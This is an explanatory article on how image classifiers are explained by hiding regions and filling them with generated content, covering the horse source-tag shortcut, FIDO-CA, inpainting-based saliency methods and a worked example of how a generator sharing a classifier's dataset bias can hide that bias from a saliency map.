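# When generated images hide a classifier's bias: the faithfulness of explanations built on synthetic inputs

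## What does it mean to explain a classifier with synthetic inputs?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". It learns from labelled photographs, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up applying, so researchers have developed methods for explaining its decisions. Many of these methods alter the picture and record how the score changes. The altered picture is a synthetic input because its new pixels come from a simple rule or a second model, not a camera. The source of those pixels can affect whether the explanation is right.

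A horse detector shows why classifiers need explaining. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering twenty kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. It describes the edges in many small patches, compares each patch with a learned vocabulary of 256 typical patterns, and records how the patches as a group deviate from that vocabulary. It does this for the whole picture and separately for seven parts of it, such as the lower left quarter, so each part gets its own numbers. A linear classifier then combines all the numbers into a weighted score. The other was a deep neural network that had already learned from ImageNet, a far larger collection, and that the team trained further on photographs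 from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

The two classifiers did about equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

To find out what produced the scores, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's output score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed, until every pixel has a share. Drawn as colours over the picture, the shares form a saliency map, a heatmap that marks the regions said to matter for the output. The network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. Apparently nobody had noticed that about a fifth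 of the horse pictures carried such a tag.

The team then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly scored this image as containing no horse, but it scored the same car as a horse once they pasted in the tag. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had reported the tag four years earlier in *Analyzing Classifiers*. Both papers found that the classifier's decision depended on the tag, but the earlier one describes the Fisher vector heatmap as changing completely once the tag is gone, whereas the later one reports that only the heat over the tag vanishes.

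The tag is a *cue*, a feature that goes with a class in the training data without being part of it. *Dataset bias* is the imbalance in the data that makes a cue informative, here that tags appear on horse pictures and hardly anywhere else. A *shortcut* is a classifier's reliance on a cue instead of the object it is meant to recognise. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities study the same failure under different terms and seldom cite each other. One of these terms, "Clever Hans", comes from a real horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

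The usual account of this case is slightly simplified. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps by similarity, they found four strategies for recognising "horse". One relied on the tag in upright pictures, one on the tag in wide pictures, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and one on the horse and rider. The network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding that image preparation had added at the borders, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network ignored the tag because it was pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses, and so already had filters sensitive to the animal. That is a reasonable guess, but the two classifiers also differ in design, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of design from that of pretraining.

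Test accuracy did not reveal the shortcut because the test photographs contain the tag about as often as the training photographs do. A classifier that identifies horses by the tag does equally well on both sets, and a single average over the test set does not separate tagged horses from untagged ones. The boat class has the same problem with a larger cue, the water. The Fisher vector classifier scored 70.88% on boats, not far below the network's 77.20%, yet its heatmap mostly highlighted the water. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, it strongly rejected "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". Delzer and Bender note that validation and test sets often share the bias of the training set, so accuracy stays high throughout development and may drop sharply once the cue disappears. Accuracy alone can expose a shortcut only if it is measured separately on *bias-conflicting images*, real images that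 break the usual link between cue and class, such as a horse without a tag.

### Hiding a region and watching the score

The researchers explained a small part of the classifier's behaviour when they cut out the tag they suspected and saw the score fall. Removal-based explanation applies the same procedure to every region of a picture, without starting from a suspicion. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published methods follow this principle and differ in three choices: how they remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model they record, and how they summarize the results for a reader. They trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in everything except the factor under study.

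The simplest version hides one region at a time. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for the picture $x$, the importance of region $i$ is the drop

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without region } i).$$

Suppose a tagged photograph scores 0.90 for "horse". If hiding the corner lowers the score to 0.30, the corner gets an importance of 0.60. If hiding the horse's head lowers it only to 0.85, the head gets 0.05. Colouring each region by its importance gives a saliency map. The method needs only the classifier's scores.

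The trouble lies in the word "without". An ordinary image classifier takes a full grid of numbers and has no way of receiving a picture with a part missing. Setting the hidden pixels to zero does not tell it that information is absent; it tells it that the region is black. Covert and colleagues make the requirement precise. Write $x_S$ for the part of the picture that stays visible. What a removal method needs is a function $F(x_S)$ that equals $f(x)$ when everything is visible and otherwise does not depend on the hidden pixels at all. Since only $f$ is available, the usual way to obtain $F$ is to put something in the hole and run the classifier on the result:

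$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, \text{fill}).$$

Some methods instead train a classifier to accept images with gaps, or train a separate classifier for each pattern of missing regions. But training separate classifiers does not explain the original one.

The *fill*, the content that replaces a removed region, also affects the classifier's score. Black or grey is the easiest choice, but a photograph with a grey square on it is an *off-distribution input*, meaning an input unlike anything in the training data. Training did not shape the classifier's scores on such images, so when the score falls, the observer cannot tell whether the hidden region mattered or the square itself disturbed the result.

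Blurring can also produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, and it often fails to remove what it covers. Covert and colleagues point out that a large, soft shape such as a mountain survives blurring, so the hidden part still influences the score and the requirement on $F$ is not met.

Random noise has the opposite fault, since it can add features that the original image lacks. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) illustrates this with a drawing of an entirely black image in which a cat-shaped region is kept and the rest is filled with noise. The region stands out as a black cat, and a classifier detects a cat that the original image never contained. Each pixel of noise is independent of its neighbours, whereas in real pictures a patch of plain black usually continues as plain black.

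What one would like to have in the hole is whatever could really have been there. Formally, this is an average of the classifier's score over all real pictures $X$ that agree with the visible part:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way to remove a feature while staying consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But it is hard to compute because, as *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* notes, a visible region large enough to indicate the class will in all likelihood occur only once in any reasonably complex dataset. Only one photograph shows that horse in that pose, so averaging doesn't help. Researchers have therefore turned to models that generate images to estimate what else might have surrounded the horse.

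### What the generators learn

A *generator*, in the sense used from here on, is any model that produces the synthetic inputs. Four kinds matter for explanation methods.

An inpainter is a model trained to restore hidden parts of photographs convincingly. It learns which content tends to go with which surroundings, for example, that grass continues under a fence and a horse's neck ends in a head. It is the most direct substitute for the average above. FIDO-CA, one of the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues catalogued, uses an inpainter to generate its fills.

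An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. It is trained to minimise the difference between the original and the copy. Because the code is too short to hold every pixel, the model has to learn the regularities of its training images and use them to fill in the rest. As a result, it reproduces common structure well but tends to blur rare details or replace them with more usual ones.

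A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The first turns random numbers into images, and the second learns to distinguish those images from real training photographs. The first uses feedback from the second to learn to produce images that could pass for training photographs. Training doesn't require it to cover every kind of picture in the training set, and GANs often leave some kinds out.

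A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Engineers add random noise to training photographs, from a light grain to complete static, and train a network to estimate the noise so that a program can subtract it. To do this well, the network must learn what kind of picture is likely to lie beneath the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure static and removes the noise in many small steps. It can also start from a real photograph with some noise added, which produces an image with the same rough layout but new detail.

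Explanation methods use these models in two ways. Some keep most of the photograph and use the generator to fill a hole, which yields a saliency map by the procedure described above. Others use it to redraw the entire picture, often producing a *counterfactual image*, an altered version of the input made to change the classifier's output. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and a person then compares the two pictures to see which features mattered. If removing only the tag changes the output from "horse" to "non-horse", the comparison shows that the classifier used the tag as a shortcut.

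### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the classifier actually uses. An explanation or image is *plausible* if it looks realistic or sensible to people, whether or not it is faithful. People who inspect explanations can easily confuse the two because they usually know what a horse looks like but not what the classifier computes.

In the horse case, the heat in the corner was implausible, since nobody would recognise a horse by a line of text, but the cutting and pasting confirmed that it was faithful. If the map had highlighted the horse and rider instead, most viewers would have accepted it, but it would have been false.

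Bach and colleagues judged their heatmaps on both plausibility and faithfulness. For plausibility, they observed that it makes sense for a classifier to find wheels relevant to bicycles, rail tracks to trains and tableware to dining tables. To test faithfulness, they ranked the regions of each picture by heat, overwrote them with random content from the hottest down, and averaged the score over repeated random draws. The score fell faster than when they overwrote regions in random order, so the heat did track something the classifier relied on. This is good evidence, though the test has the weakness of random fills, because the classifier is again responding to pictures unlike those it learned from.

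Generators make the input more plausible. If a generator fills a hole in an image with realistic grass, the classifier receives something closer to its training photographs. But a realistic fill does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* argues, without testing it experimentally, that a generator trained on photographs in which horses and source tags appear together may paint a tag back in wherever a horse appears. The saliency map can then mark the horse as sufficient for the decision, even though the classifier relies on the repainted tag and would fail on real horses without one.

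## How do generated fills produce a saliency map, and what did they improve?

A repainted tag can distort a saliency map because a region's importance is calculated from the classifier's score for a picture whose missing part the generator has drawn. Two papers started this approach. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new saliency method designed around generated fills. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) put an inpainter into three older methods that had relied on grey patches or blur.

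### Averaging over the fills

The ideal fill was an average over all real pictures that agree with the visible part. Chang and colleagues replace those real pictures with ones that a generator has completed. Write $r$ for the hidden region, $x_{\setminus r}$ for the rest of the picture, and $p_G$ for the probabilities that the generator assigns to possible fills. The classifier's score with $r$ unseen is then

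$$F_G(x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_r \sim p_G(\hat{x}_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\left[f(x_{\setminus r}, \hat{x}_r)\right].$$

To estimate the classifier's score without a region, a program cuts the region out of the picture, uses the generator to fill the hole, and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this with new fills and averages the scores. The region's importance is the drop from the original score to this average, $f(x) - F_G(x_{\setminus r})$.

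Suppose a photograph scores 0.90 for "horse" and the program hides the head. The generator draws four replacement heads, and the classifier returns 0.88, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.84. Their mean is 0.87, so the head gets an importance of only 0.03. A grey square over the head might have cut the score to 0.55. Generated fills give a region little importance when the rest of the picture makes its contents easy to predict, as a visible horse's neck does for the head.

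The formula also makes the explanation depend on $p_G$. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be no better than the generator's estimate of what belongs in the hole, and they expected this limit to ease as generators improved. Better generators should produce more realistic fills, but because they model their training photographs more closely, they also pick up more of the imbalances in them.

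### FIDO

Hiding one region at a time misses regions that work together, and nobody can test every combination. Even on a coarse grid of 56 × 56 cells there are $2^{3136}$ ways to choose which cells to hide. The method that Chang and colleagues propose is FIDO, short for "fill in the dropout region". It searches this space by learning a probability for each pixel:

1. The program gives every pixel a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5. It learns these probabilities on the 56 × 56 grid and enlarges them to the full 224 × 224 pixels.
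2. It tosses a weighted coin for each pixel. The result is a mask $z$, with $z = 1$ for a kept pixel and $z = 0$ for a dropped one. Each round uses a small batch of such masks.
3. For each mask, the generator sees the kept pixels and draws an image $\hat{x}$ to supply the others. The combined picture is $\phi(x, z) = z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat{x}$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.
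4. The classifier scores each combined picture. FIDO converts its probability $p$ for the class into log-odds, $s = \log p - \log(1 - p)$.
5. The program adjusts the keep probabilities by gradient descent, in the direction that improves the objective. A coin toss has no gradient, so it uses a smooth approximation to the toss.

After 300 batches, about a minute's work on one graphics processor, the learned probabilities serve as the saliency map.

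The objective can take two forms, both borrowed from an earlier saliency method. One looks for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score. The other looks for the smallest region that is enough, when everything else is filled in, to keep the score high. In symbols, with $\lambda$ setting the price of each pixel, the program minimises one of

$$L_{\text{delete}} = \mathbb{E}\left[s(\phi) + \lambda \cdot \text{pixels dropped}\right], \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-s(\phi) + \lambda \cdot \text{pixels kept}\right].$$

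The published equations swap the two area penalties. The paper defines $z = 0$ as dropped, yet its deletion objective penalises $z$, the kept pixels, and its keeping objective penalises $1 - z$, the dropped ones. As written, the deletion objective would reward deleting the whole picture, and the keeping objective would reward keeping all of it. The equations match the paper's descriptions only if 1 means "dropped", so this is presumably a notation error.

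Chang and colleagues found that the deletion objective produced more stray marks on the map, and they used the keeping objective for most of their experiments. They explain that an ImageNet classifier has 999 other classes to choose from, so many changes can lower one class's score, including meaningless patterns of pixels. Raising the score of one particular class is harder, so meaningless patterns are less likely to do it.

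They then compared six fills on ImageNet. Three were simple rules: the average colour, a blur and random colours. The other three used the surroundings: the mean of the neighbouring pixels, a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that also models how codes are distributed), and an inpainting GAN called Contextual Attention. Covert and colleagues' catalogue lists FIDO with this GAN as FIDO-CA. In one test, the team dropped random pixels from 1,000 pictures, filled the gaps, and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class. The autoencoder and the GAN restored that probability best. This suggests that their fills were realistic, but a generator would also do well if it added evidence for the class that the remaining pixels did not contain.

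A second test replaced pixels in order, starting with the most salient, and counted how many had to change before the classifier's score fell by a given fraction. On 1,533 pictures, FIDO-CA's maps required the fewest changes. The replacement pixels came from the same GAN that FIDO-CA uses, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge may favour it. But maps made with the autoencoder or the neighbouring-pixel average also beat those made with the simple rules, so the advantage doesn't come only from using the same GAN to make and test the maps.

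FIDO-CA's results were weaker on locating objects. The usual test draws a box around the highlighted part of the saliency map and counts an error if it overlaps too little with a box that a person drew around the object. FIDO-CA's error rate was 57.0%, worse than the 46.9% from placing a box in the middle of every picture. FIDO-CA did best on a different measure, which crops the picture to the highlighted region and rewards a small crop that the classifier still recognises. The two results are compatible because FIDO-CA tends to mark a few informative pixels, whereas the human boxes enclose the whole object.

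Some of those pixels lay outside the object. In one photograph of a fish, the map included parts of the surrounding net, which Chang and colleagues interpret as context that the classifier used. The GAN's replacement for the net apparently supported the score less than the net did. This is only one picture, but it shows that a generated fill can leave a contextual cue visible on the map.

The generator alone did not account for the gains. When the team used the same GAN in an older method that learns a continuous mask, the maps were either too diffuse or too sparse, depending on a threshold, and the scores were much worse than FIDO-CA's.

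### An inpainter in three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen wanted to isolate the effect of the fill, so they started from methods that people already used:

- Sliding Patch (SP) moves a grey square of 29 × 29 pixels across the picture and records the drop in the class probability at each position.
- LIME divides the picture into 50 patches of similar colour, greys out random sets of them 1,000 times, and fits a simple model that gives each patch a weight.
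- Meaningful Perturbation (MP) learns the smallest area that it must blur to lower the class probability.

MP2 is a rebuilt version of MP, which was too unstable for a clean comparison. It starts with nothing hidden, hides two more pixels at a time where the gradient is largest, and stops when the class probability reaches chance. SP-G, LIME-G and MP2-G are the same methods with the grey or blur replaced by the output of DeepFill-v1, the inpainter that also serves as the GAN in FIDO-CA. None of them computes the formula's full average for a given hole. SP-G, for example, uses only one fill at each position of the square.

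Their examples show why filling a region with grey is a poor way to simulate its removal. The classifier assigned a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. Covering part of the car with grey reduced this to 0.391, but greying out patches of the background, with the car still in view, reduced it to 0.003. Of 100,000 images that LIME had partly greyed out, the classifier labelled about 20.5% as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With inpainted fills, the labels were spread almost evenly across the classes. A large grey square placed entirely outside the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square.

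Agarwal and Nguyen also tested how thoroughly each fill removes an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and asked another ImageNet classifier to name the species. The classifier correctly named 92.3% of the untouched birds, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after grey filling, 8.9% after inpainting, and 4.4% after filling with random noise. Blurred birds were therefore about three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, and greyed-out birds about 1.5 times, although the paper's summary gives a factor of three for both. Noise can itself confuse a classifier, so a low figure does not prove that a fill is good.

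The remaining 8.9% is far above the 0.1% expected by chance with a thousand classes. The classifier may have recognised species by their habitat, by bits of plumage that the cut-out missed, or by something the inpainter drew. The experiment doesn't separate these, and only the last would be a fault of the generator.

To compare the maps, Agarwal and Nguyen used 2,000 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet and another 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The table gives three of their measures. Localisation error is the share of ImageNet pictures in which the box around the hot region does not match the box drawn by a human. The deletion score measures how much of the class probability remains as pixels are set to zero, starting with the hottest, so lower is better. Rank agreement measures how similarly two maps of the same ImageNet picture rank its pixels when a setting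 changes: the patch size for SP, the random seed for LIME, and the mask size for MP2. For this measure, higher is better.

| Method | Fill | Localisation error | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | grey | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.2560 | 0.404 |
| SP-G | inpainted | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.1944 | 0.317 |
| LIME | grey | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1919 | 0.573 |
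| LIME-G | inpainted | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1582 | 0.667 |
| MP | blur | 29.35% | 0.1654 | 0.2014 | – |
| MP2 | blur | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 | 0.522 |
| MP2-G | inpainted | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 | 0.698 |
| FIDO-CA | inpainted | 27.9% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 | – |

The inpainter improved localisation and deletion in all three methods, though some of the gains are small. Localisation error fell by about 5.3 points from MP to MP2-G, but 4.95 of those came from the redesign, which still used blur, and only 0.37 from the inpainter. SP-G hardly improves on drawing a box around the entire picture, which requires no map. The paper gives the error for that box as 39.7% in one place and 38.56% in another, and SP-G's 38.95% beats only the first. According to the text, MP2-G did best on the deletion test, but LIME-G has the lower (better) score on both datasets.

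Localisation errors are not comparable across the two papers. FIDO-CA's error is 57.0% in one and 27.9% in the other, and the error for a box around the entire picture also differs, at 59.7% and about 39%. Chang and colleagues used all 50,000 validation pictures and a fixed threshold for FIDO's maps, while Agarwal and Nguyen used correctly classified pictures and tuned the threshold on a separate set.

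Generated fills improved robustness most for LIME. When LIME divided pictures into 150 patches, which makes its random sampling sparser, rank agreement rose from 0.155 to 0.379. For SP, the same measure fell from 0.404 to 0.317, although two other measures of similarity favoured SP-G. On birds and other medium-sized objects, plain LIME was often more stable than the version with generated fills. In examples of this kind, the class probability stayed high after inpainting, and a score that barely changes whichever patch the program hides gives little information about which patches matter. Agarwal and Nguyen connect the pattern to the kinds of picture that the inpainter can complete.

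Neither localisation nor deletion establishes whether the maps are faithful. Localisation gives higher scores to maps that highlight the object, so the Fisher vector classifier's map would have counted as an error for highlighting the source tag, even though the classifier did rely on the tag. Deletion measures the classifier's response, but to images with blanked-out pixels, the kind of off-distribution input that the inpainter was supposed to avoid.

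### Drawing a background around a kept object

The two papers use different objectives. FIDO-CA keeps a small part of the picture and fills in the rest with a GAN. Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 photographs of birds, keeping the bird and generating the background with DeepFill-v1. The generated backgrounds contained feathers and beaks copied from the bird. When they removed the bird instead, the inpainter usually produced a believable scene. They attribute the difference to the inpainter's training, which taught it to replace an object with content that matches the background, and they chose the deletion objective for MP2-G.

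Their criticism concerns what an inpainter can draw, whereas Chang and colleagues worried about how a search can exploit a classifier. Both may be right. MP2 adds pixels step by step to a mask of only 28 × 28 cells, so it is probably less able to produce meaningless patterns than FIDO's search. MP2-G scored better than FIDO-CA, but the methods differ in their grids and search procedures as well as their objectives, so the comparison does not show that deletion is better in general.

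The copied feathers affect the saliency map as well as the image quality. If a program keeps a bird's wing and the inpainter surrounds it with more feathers, a high score for the picture reflects both the wing and the added feathers, but the map attributes the score to the wing alone.

### The data behind the inpainters

Agarwal and Nguyen paired each classifier with an inpainter trained on the same dataset, either ImageNet or Places365. This was sensible, since the averaging formula calls for fills that resemble the classifier's training photographs. They also knew of no other public inpainters that covered both datasets, except a later version of DeepFill that gave similar results. But the pairing means that both models could have learned any cue linked to a class in the data. The localisation and deletion scores cannot reveal such a shared bias, because neither tests the classifier on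 real pictures that lack the cue.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) connects the two models more tightly. It trains a selector to pick a fixed number of small blocks from a picture, for example four blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. One generator rebuilds the picture from the chosen blocks, and a second rebuilds it from everything else. The classifier then scores both reconstructions. The selector learns to choose blocks that allow a good reconstruction while leaving too little for the second generator to rebuild the picture well.

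Both generators train on the classifier's dataset, and they are trained partly to produce reconstructions that the classifier labels correctly. They therefore learn to draw what the classifier responds to. Training also penalizes pixel-by-pixel differences from the original, which limits how much the reconstruction can differ but does not discourage the generators from drawing a cue that the original contains.

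### Fills from diffusion models

Recent work often uses large diffusion models that other organisations trained for general image editing. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to grade saliency maps made by other methods. They remove the 10% to 50% of an image with the highest saliency and have the model redraw that area, using the name of the classifier's second-choice class as the prompt. If the map marked the right pixels, the classifier should switch to that class. They restrict the test to classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, since it fails on some of ImageNet's finer distinctions.

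One reason to use a generator to grade maps rather than make them is that grading takes less computation. Cohen and colleagues say that a fully inpainting-based map takes 300 or more iterations, while their test takes 10. They also found that their test's rankings agreed better with people's preferences than rankings based on deleting or blurring pixels did, and they infer that the test captures both faithfulness and plausibility. The agreement is evidence for plausibility, but their stronger result for faithfulness is that the test separated real maps from random ones, which the older tests often failed to do.

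The prompt also makes the fill depend on a class name, whereas in the averaging formula it depends only on the visible pixels. Some methods for counterfactual images go further and use the classifier to guide the generation. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) changes only a chosen region, which it inpaints under guidance from the classifier. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to select the regions that a diffusion model may alter. Such fills show what could change the decision rather than what would ordinarily have been in the hole.

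In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a general image generator to test a specialised harbour seal detector. They had fine-tuned the detector on 1,897 drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska. They used Stable Diffusion, through a commercial service, to replace the seals in 44 test photographs with ice or water. The detector then found nothing in 36 of them. The team concludes that the detector relied on the seals' shape rather than the surroundings.

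The removals alone do not fully support that conclusion, because a detector might need both the seal and the ice. The team also pasted the original seals onto new backgrounds, including offices and cityscapes. The detector missed the seals in only 6.4% of these 660 composites, although it missed them in 31.8% of those with beaches. The composites are better evidence against reliance on context because the seals in them were real. Replacing seals with boats was less conclusive, since only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a believable boat, and the detector identified half of those as seals.

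Here the generator and the detector were trained on different collections, so Stable Diffusion is unlikely to have learned a quirk of the Glacier Bay photographs. Both could still have learned a common association, such as seals with ice. Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned pictures from the web, where seals often lie on ice, and Aghakishiyeva and colleagues warn that diffusion models carry implicit assumptions about what belongs in a scene. An ImageNet classifier's training data is even less separate from Stable Diffusion's, because ImageNet's photographs also came from the web.

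Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, treat the generator's assumptions as something to test. They study 19 vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, and measure an object's importance by how much the description changes when the object is removed. They used Nano Banana 2, a Google image model, to remove objects one at a time, producing 1,306 altered versions of 307 scenes. Fourteen people checked that the removals had worked. Placing each object's measurement on its outline in the scene produces a saliency map.

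The most important object in a scene was the one whose removal changed the descriptions most. This object was the same for the model and for people in 57% to 65% of scenes, depending on the model, while separate groups of people matched each other in 73%. Part of the measured change might have come from what the generator drew in the gap, so Wen and colleagues redid every removal with an older GAN-based inpainter and repeated the evaluation. The difference between models and people remained. This makes it unlikely that the result came from the quirks of one generator, but it does not rule out an association that both generators had learned.

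An editing model may also change more than the hole. When Nano Banana 2 removed a television from one scene, the pink glow on the wall behind it disappeared too. That is realistic, but the change in the description then measures the effect of the television and its light together. Wen and colleagues found that changes outside the hole had little connection with the size of the removed object and did not explain their main findings.

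Medical researchers more often train a generator on images from their own field, and they can choose which images to include. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes a diffusion model that replaces marked lesions with healthy tissue and was trained only on mammograms that radiologists had graded as normal. Its images are meant as extra training data for a classifier, not as a way to explain one, but training only on normal scans could also help an explanation method. A generator trained without lesions can't learn which surroundings go with them, so it is unlikely to paint the lesion back. It could still reproduce any cue that also appears on healthy scans.

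Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using a generator to explain a classifier, because this explains one black box with another. When a generated picture changes a diagnosis, they argue, an observer can hardly tell whether the change reflects the classifier, what the generator learned to treat as normal, or an accident of the search. Training a generator also takes a lot of data, which hospitals often lack. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that assign importance to parts of an input, lists training and validating these generators as an open problem. The usual scores for image generators measure how realistic or statistically likely their output is, and the taxonomy questions whether that is the right standard when the generated fills determine what an explanation shows.

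## How can a bias shared by generator and classifier vanish from the map?

A generated fill can hide a classifier's shortcut when the generator has learned the same link between cue and class. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* argues in an appendix that this *shared bias* defeats an explanation, and supports the argument with a drawing but no experiment.

The drawing starts with a photograph of a ship at sea and a faulty classifier that recognises ships by the water around them. An explanation method keeps the ship and has a generator fill in the rest of the picture. Every ship in the training data is on water, so the generator adds water again. The classifier responds to the generated water and returns "ship". The ship alone appears to be enough for the decision, and the classifier's dependence on water goes undetected.

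The text makes the same argument with the repainted source tag, which lets a classifier that has learned nothing about horses give the right answer. The paper concludes that such an explanation will miss exactly the important cases. It is more careful about how often this happens, saying only that a generator trained on the classifier's dataset "might" pick up the classifier's biases.

The caption compares the drawing to the work of Agarwal and Nguyen, but the drawing is closer to FIDO-CA, which keeps a small region of a picture and fills in everything else. Agarwal and Nguyen's main methods remove part of the picture and keep the rest. Shared bias distorts the two approaches' maps differently.

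### A classifier that responds only to the tag

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose half of a collection's photographs show horses, and 95% of the horse photographs and 5% of the others carry a tag. The classifier gives a score of 1 for "horse" if it finds a tag and 0 otherwise, whatever else is in the picture. The generator has learned these frequencies exactly.

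Suppose a photograph of a horse with a tag scores 1. When a program cuts out the tag, the horse is still in the image, so the generator paints a tag in 95% of its fills. The mean score is 0.95, which gives the tag an importance of 0.05. When the program cuts out the horse, the tag is still there, so the score stays at 1 and the horse gets an importance of 0. If the program keeps only the horse and fills in everything else, the mean score is again 0.95.

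The table compares this with two other fills. The first comes from a generator trained on photographs in which tags were just as common but unrelated to horses. Half the photographs in the collection carry a tag, so this generator paints a tag half the time. The second is plain grey, on the generous assumption that grey squares do not disturb the classifier.

| Measurement on a tagged horse | Generator with the same bias | Generator without the link | Grey |
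|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the tag is removed | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Drop when the horse is removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score when only the horse is kept | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Score when only the tag is kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier is the same in every column. With the biased generator, a method that removes one region at a time produces an almost blank map, while a method that tests for sufficiency rates the horse as very nearly sufficient. Neither result correctly describes a classifier that ignores horses.

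This classifier is right 95% of the time on test photographs with the same bias. Its accuracy drops to chance, 50%, when tags occur independently of horses, and it misses every horse without a tag. Neither the explanation nor the test accuracy reveals the bias, because both depend on data in which tags accompany horses.

A more accurate generator would not help, because the one in the example already models its training photographs perfectly. The better generators that Chang and colleagues hoped for would fix blurry or implausible fills, but the fills here are accurate samples from a biased collection. The appendix describes such a generator as over-representing correlations that don't exist in the real world.

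Methods based on Shapley values, which the appendix discusses at some length, give a mixed result. This way of dividing credit comes from game theory. It reveals the regions of a picture in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. With nothing visible, the biased generator paints a tag half the time, so the score starts at 0.5. Revealing the horse first raises it to 0.95, and the tag then adds 0.05. Revealing the tag first raises it straight to 1 and leaves nothing for the horse to add. The averages are

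$$\text{tag: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 + 0.05) = 0.275, \qquad \text{horse: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45 + 0) = 0.225.$$

The explanation gives the horse 45% of the credit for the classifier's decision, even though the horse had no effect on that decision. With the generator that has not learned the link between the horse and the tag, the tag gets all the credit.

### What concealment requires

The tag disappears like this only if the visible part of the picture predicts the cue, the generator has learned that link, and the user looks only at averages. If any of these conditions fails, the tag can reappear on the map, though large cues such as water are an exception.

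The more predictable a cue is, the less visible it is on the map. If a share $a$ of horse photographs and $1 - a$ of the others carry a tag, removing the tag from a tagged horse lowers the mean score by $1 - a$. The drop is 0.20 when $a$ is 80% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The classifier's accuracy on biased test data is $a$, so the better a shortcut works on that data, the less the map shows it.

The real source tag may have been too rare for the classifier's bias to vanish from the map. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it on only about a fifth of the horse photographs. A generator that had learned only this frequency would restore the tag in one fill out of five, so removing it from a tagged photograph would still lower a tag-only classifier's score by 0.80 on average. The rest of the picture could predict the tag better than that, since photographs from one source may also share a photographer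 or a riding event. Still, the horse example works best as a hypothetical case in which horses and the tag are more strongly linked than they were in the actual dataset. Ships and water are a more convincing example because photographs of ships without water are rare.

The bias can also vanish from the map when the generator has not learned the link between ships and water. Suppose a method slides a small square across the sea and fills it at each position. The generator can continue the waves from the visible water around the square, even if its training photographs contained no ships. Each fill leaves the classifier's score unchanged, so the map gives the water no importance anywhere. A large cue can go undetected in this way when the method removes only a little of it at a time. If the method removes all the water at once, the generator needs the link to infer from the ship that water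 belongs there.

A cue that the generator cannot predict stays on the map, as the net around the fish apparently did in Chang and colleagues' example.

### Do generators learn the classifier's biases?

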